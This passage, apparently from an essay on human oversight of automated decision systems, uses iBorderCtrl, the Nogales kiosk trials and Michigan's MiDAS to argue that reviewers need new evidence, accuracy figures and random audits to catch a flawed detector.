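Independent judgment alone would not be enough either. Suppose a guard reviews every traveller iBorderCtrl has flagged, ignores the score and judges by impression with average accuracy, calling 47% of liars and 39% of honest people deceptive. The table continues the example of 10,000 travellers, 100 of whom are lying. Its last row replaces the guard's impression with an imaginary check of documents or luggage that catches 90% of the flagged liars and wrongly implicates 1% of the flagged honest people.

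| | Liars accused | Honest people accused | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 74 | 2,421 | 3% |
| Software, then a guard's impression | 35 | 944 | 4% |
| Software, then a check of the facts | 66 | 24 | 73% |

A guard who goes by impression clears about 1,500 honest travellers but also half of the liars, and almost everyone still under suspicion is innocent. The factual check works because it brings in new evidence. A reviewer in Michigan could have found such evidence by asking employers for weekly pay figures, and a lecturer can find it by asking a student to explain the essay. A law that requires only a human decision allows reviewers to rely on either impressions or new evidence.

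The evidence better supports the Act's requirement that reviewers understand a system's limits. In the game-show experiment, telling people that their AI adviser was right only 20% of the time nearly eliminated the damage it did. Giving reviewers a similar warning requires an accuracy figure for the people the system will judge. iBorderCtrl's pilots did not produce one, if Breyer's account is right, and the Nogales trials were not designed to. Warning guards about automation bias in general is a poor substitute, because it does not tell them how much to discount a particular flag.

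A verdict also influences people more when they see it before forming their own view. Some officers at Nogales interviewed applicants before sending them to the kiosk. Nunamaker and colleagues regarded this as duplicated work, but it kept the kiosk from influencing the officers' first judgement. However, this order saves no time, and saving time is the main reason authorities want such systems.

An authority could also find out how often its flags are wrong by giving the same factual check to a random sample of unflagged people, without telling reviewers who was flagged. If the checks found that lies were as common among unflagged people as among flagged people, the detector would be worthless. MiDAS produced fraud findings for almost two years before the state stopped issuing them automatically, and a few hundred such checks in the first month would probably have revealed the problem.
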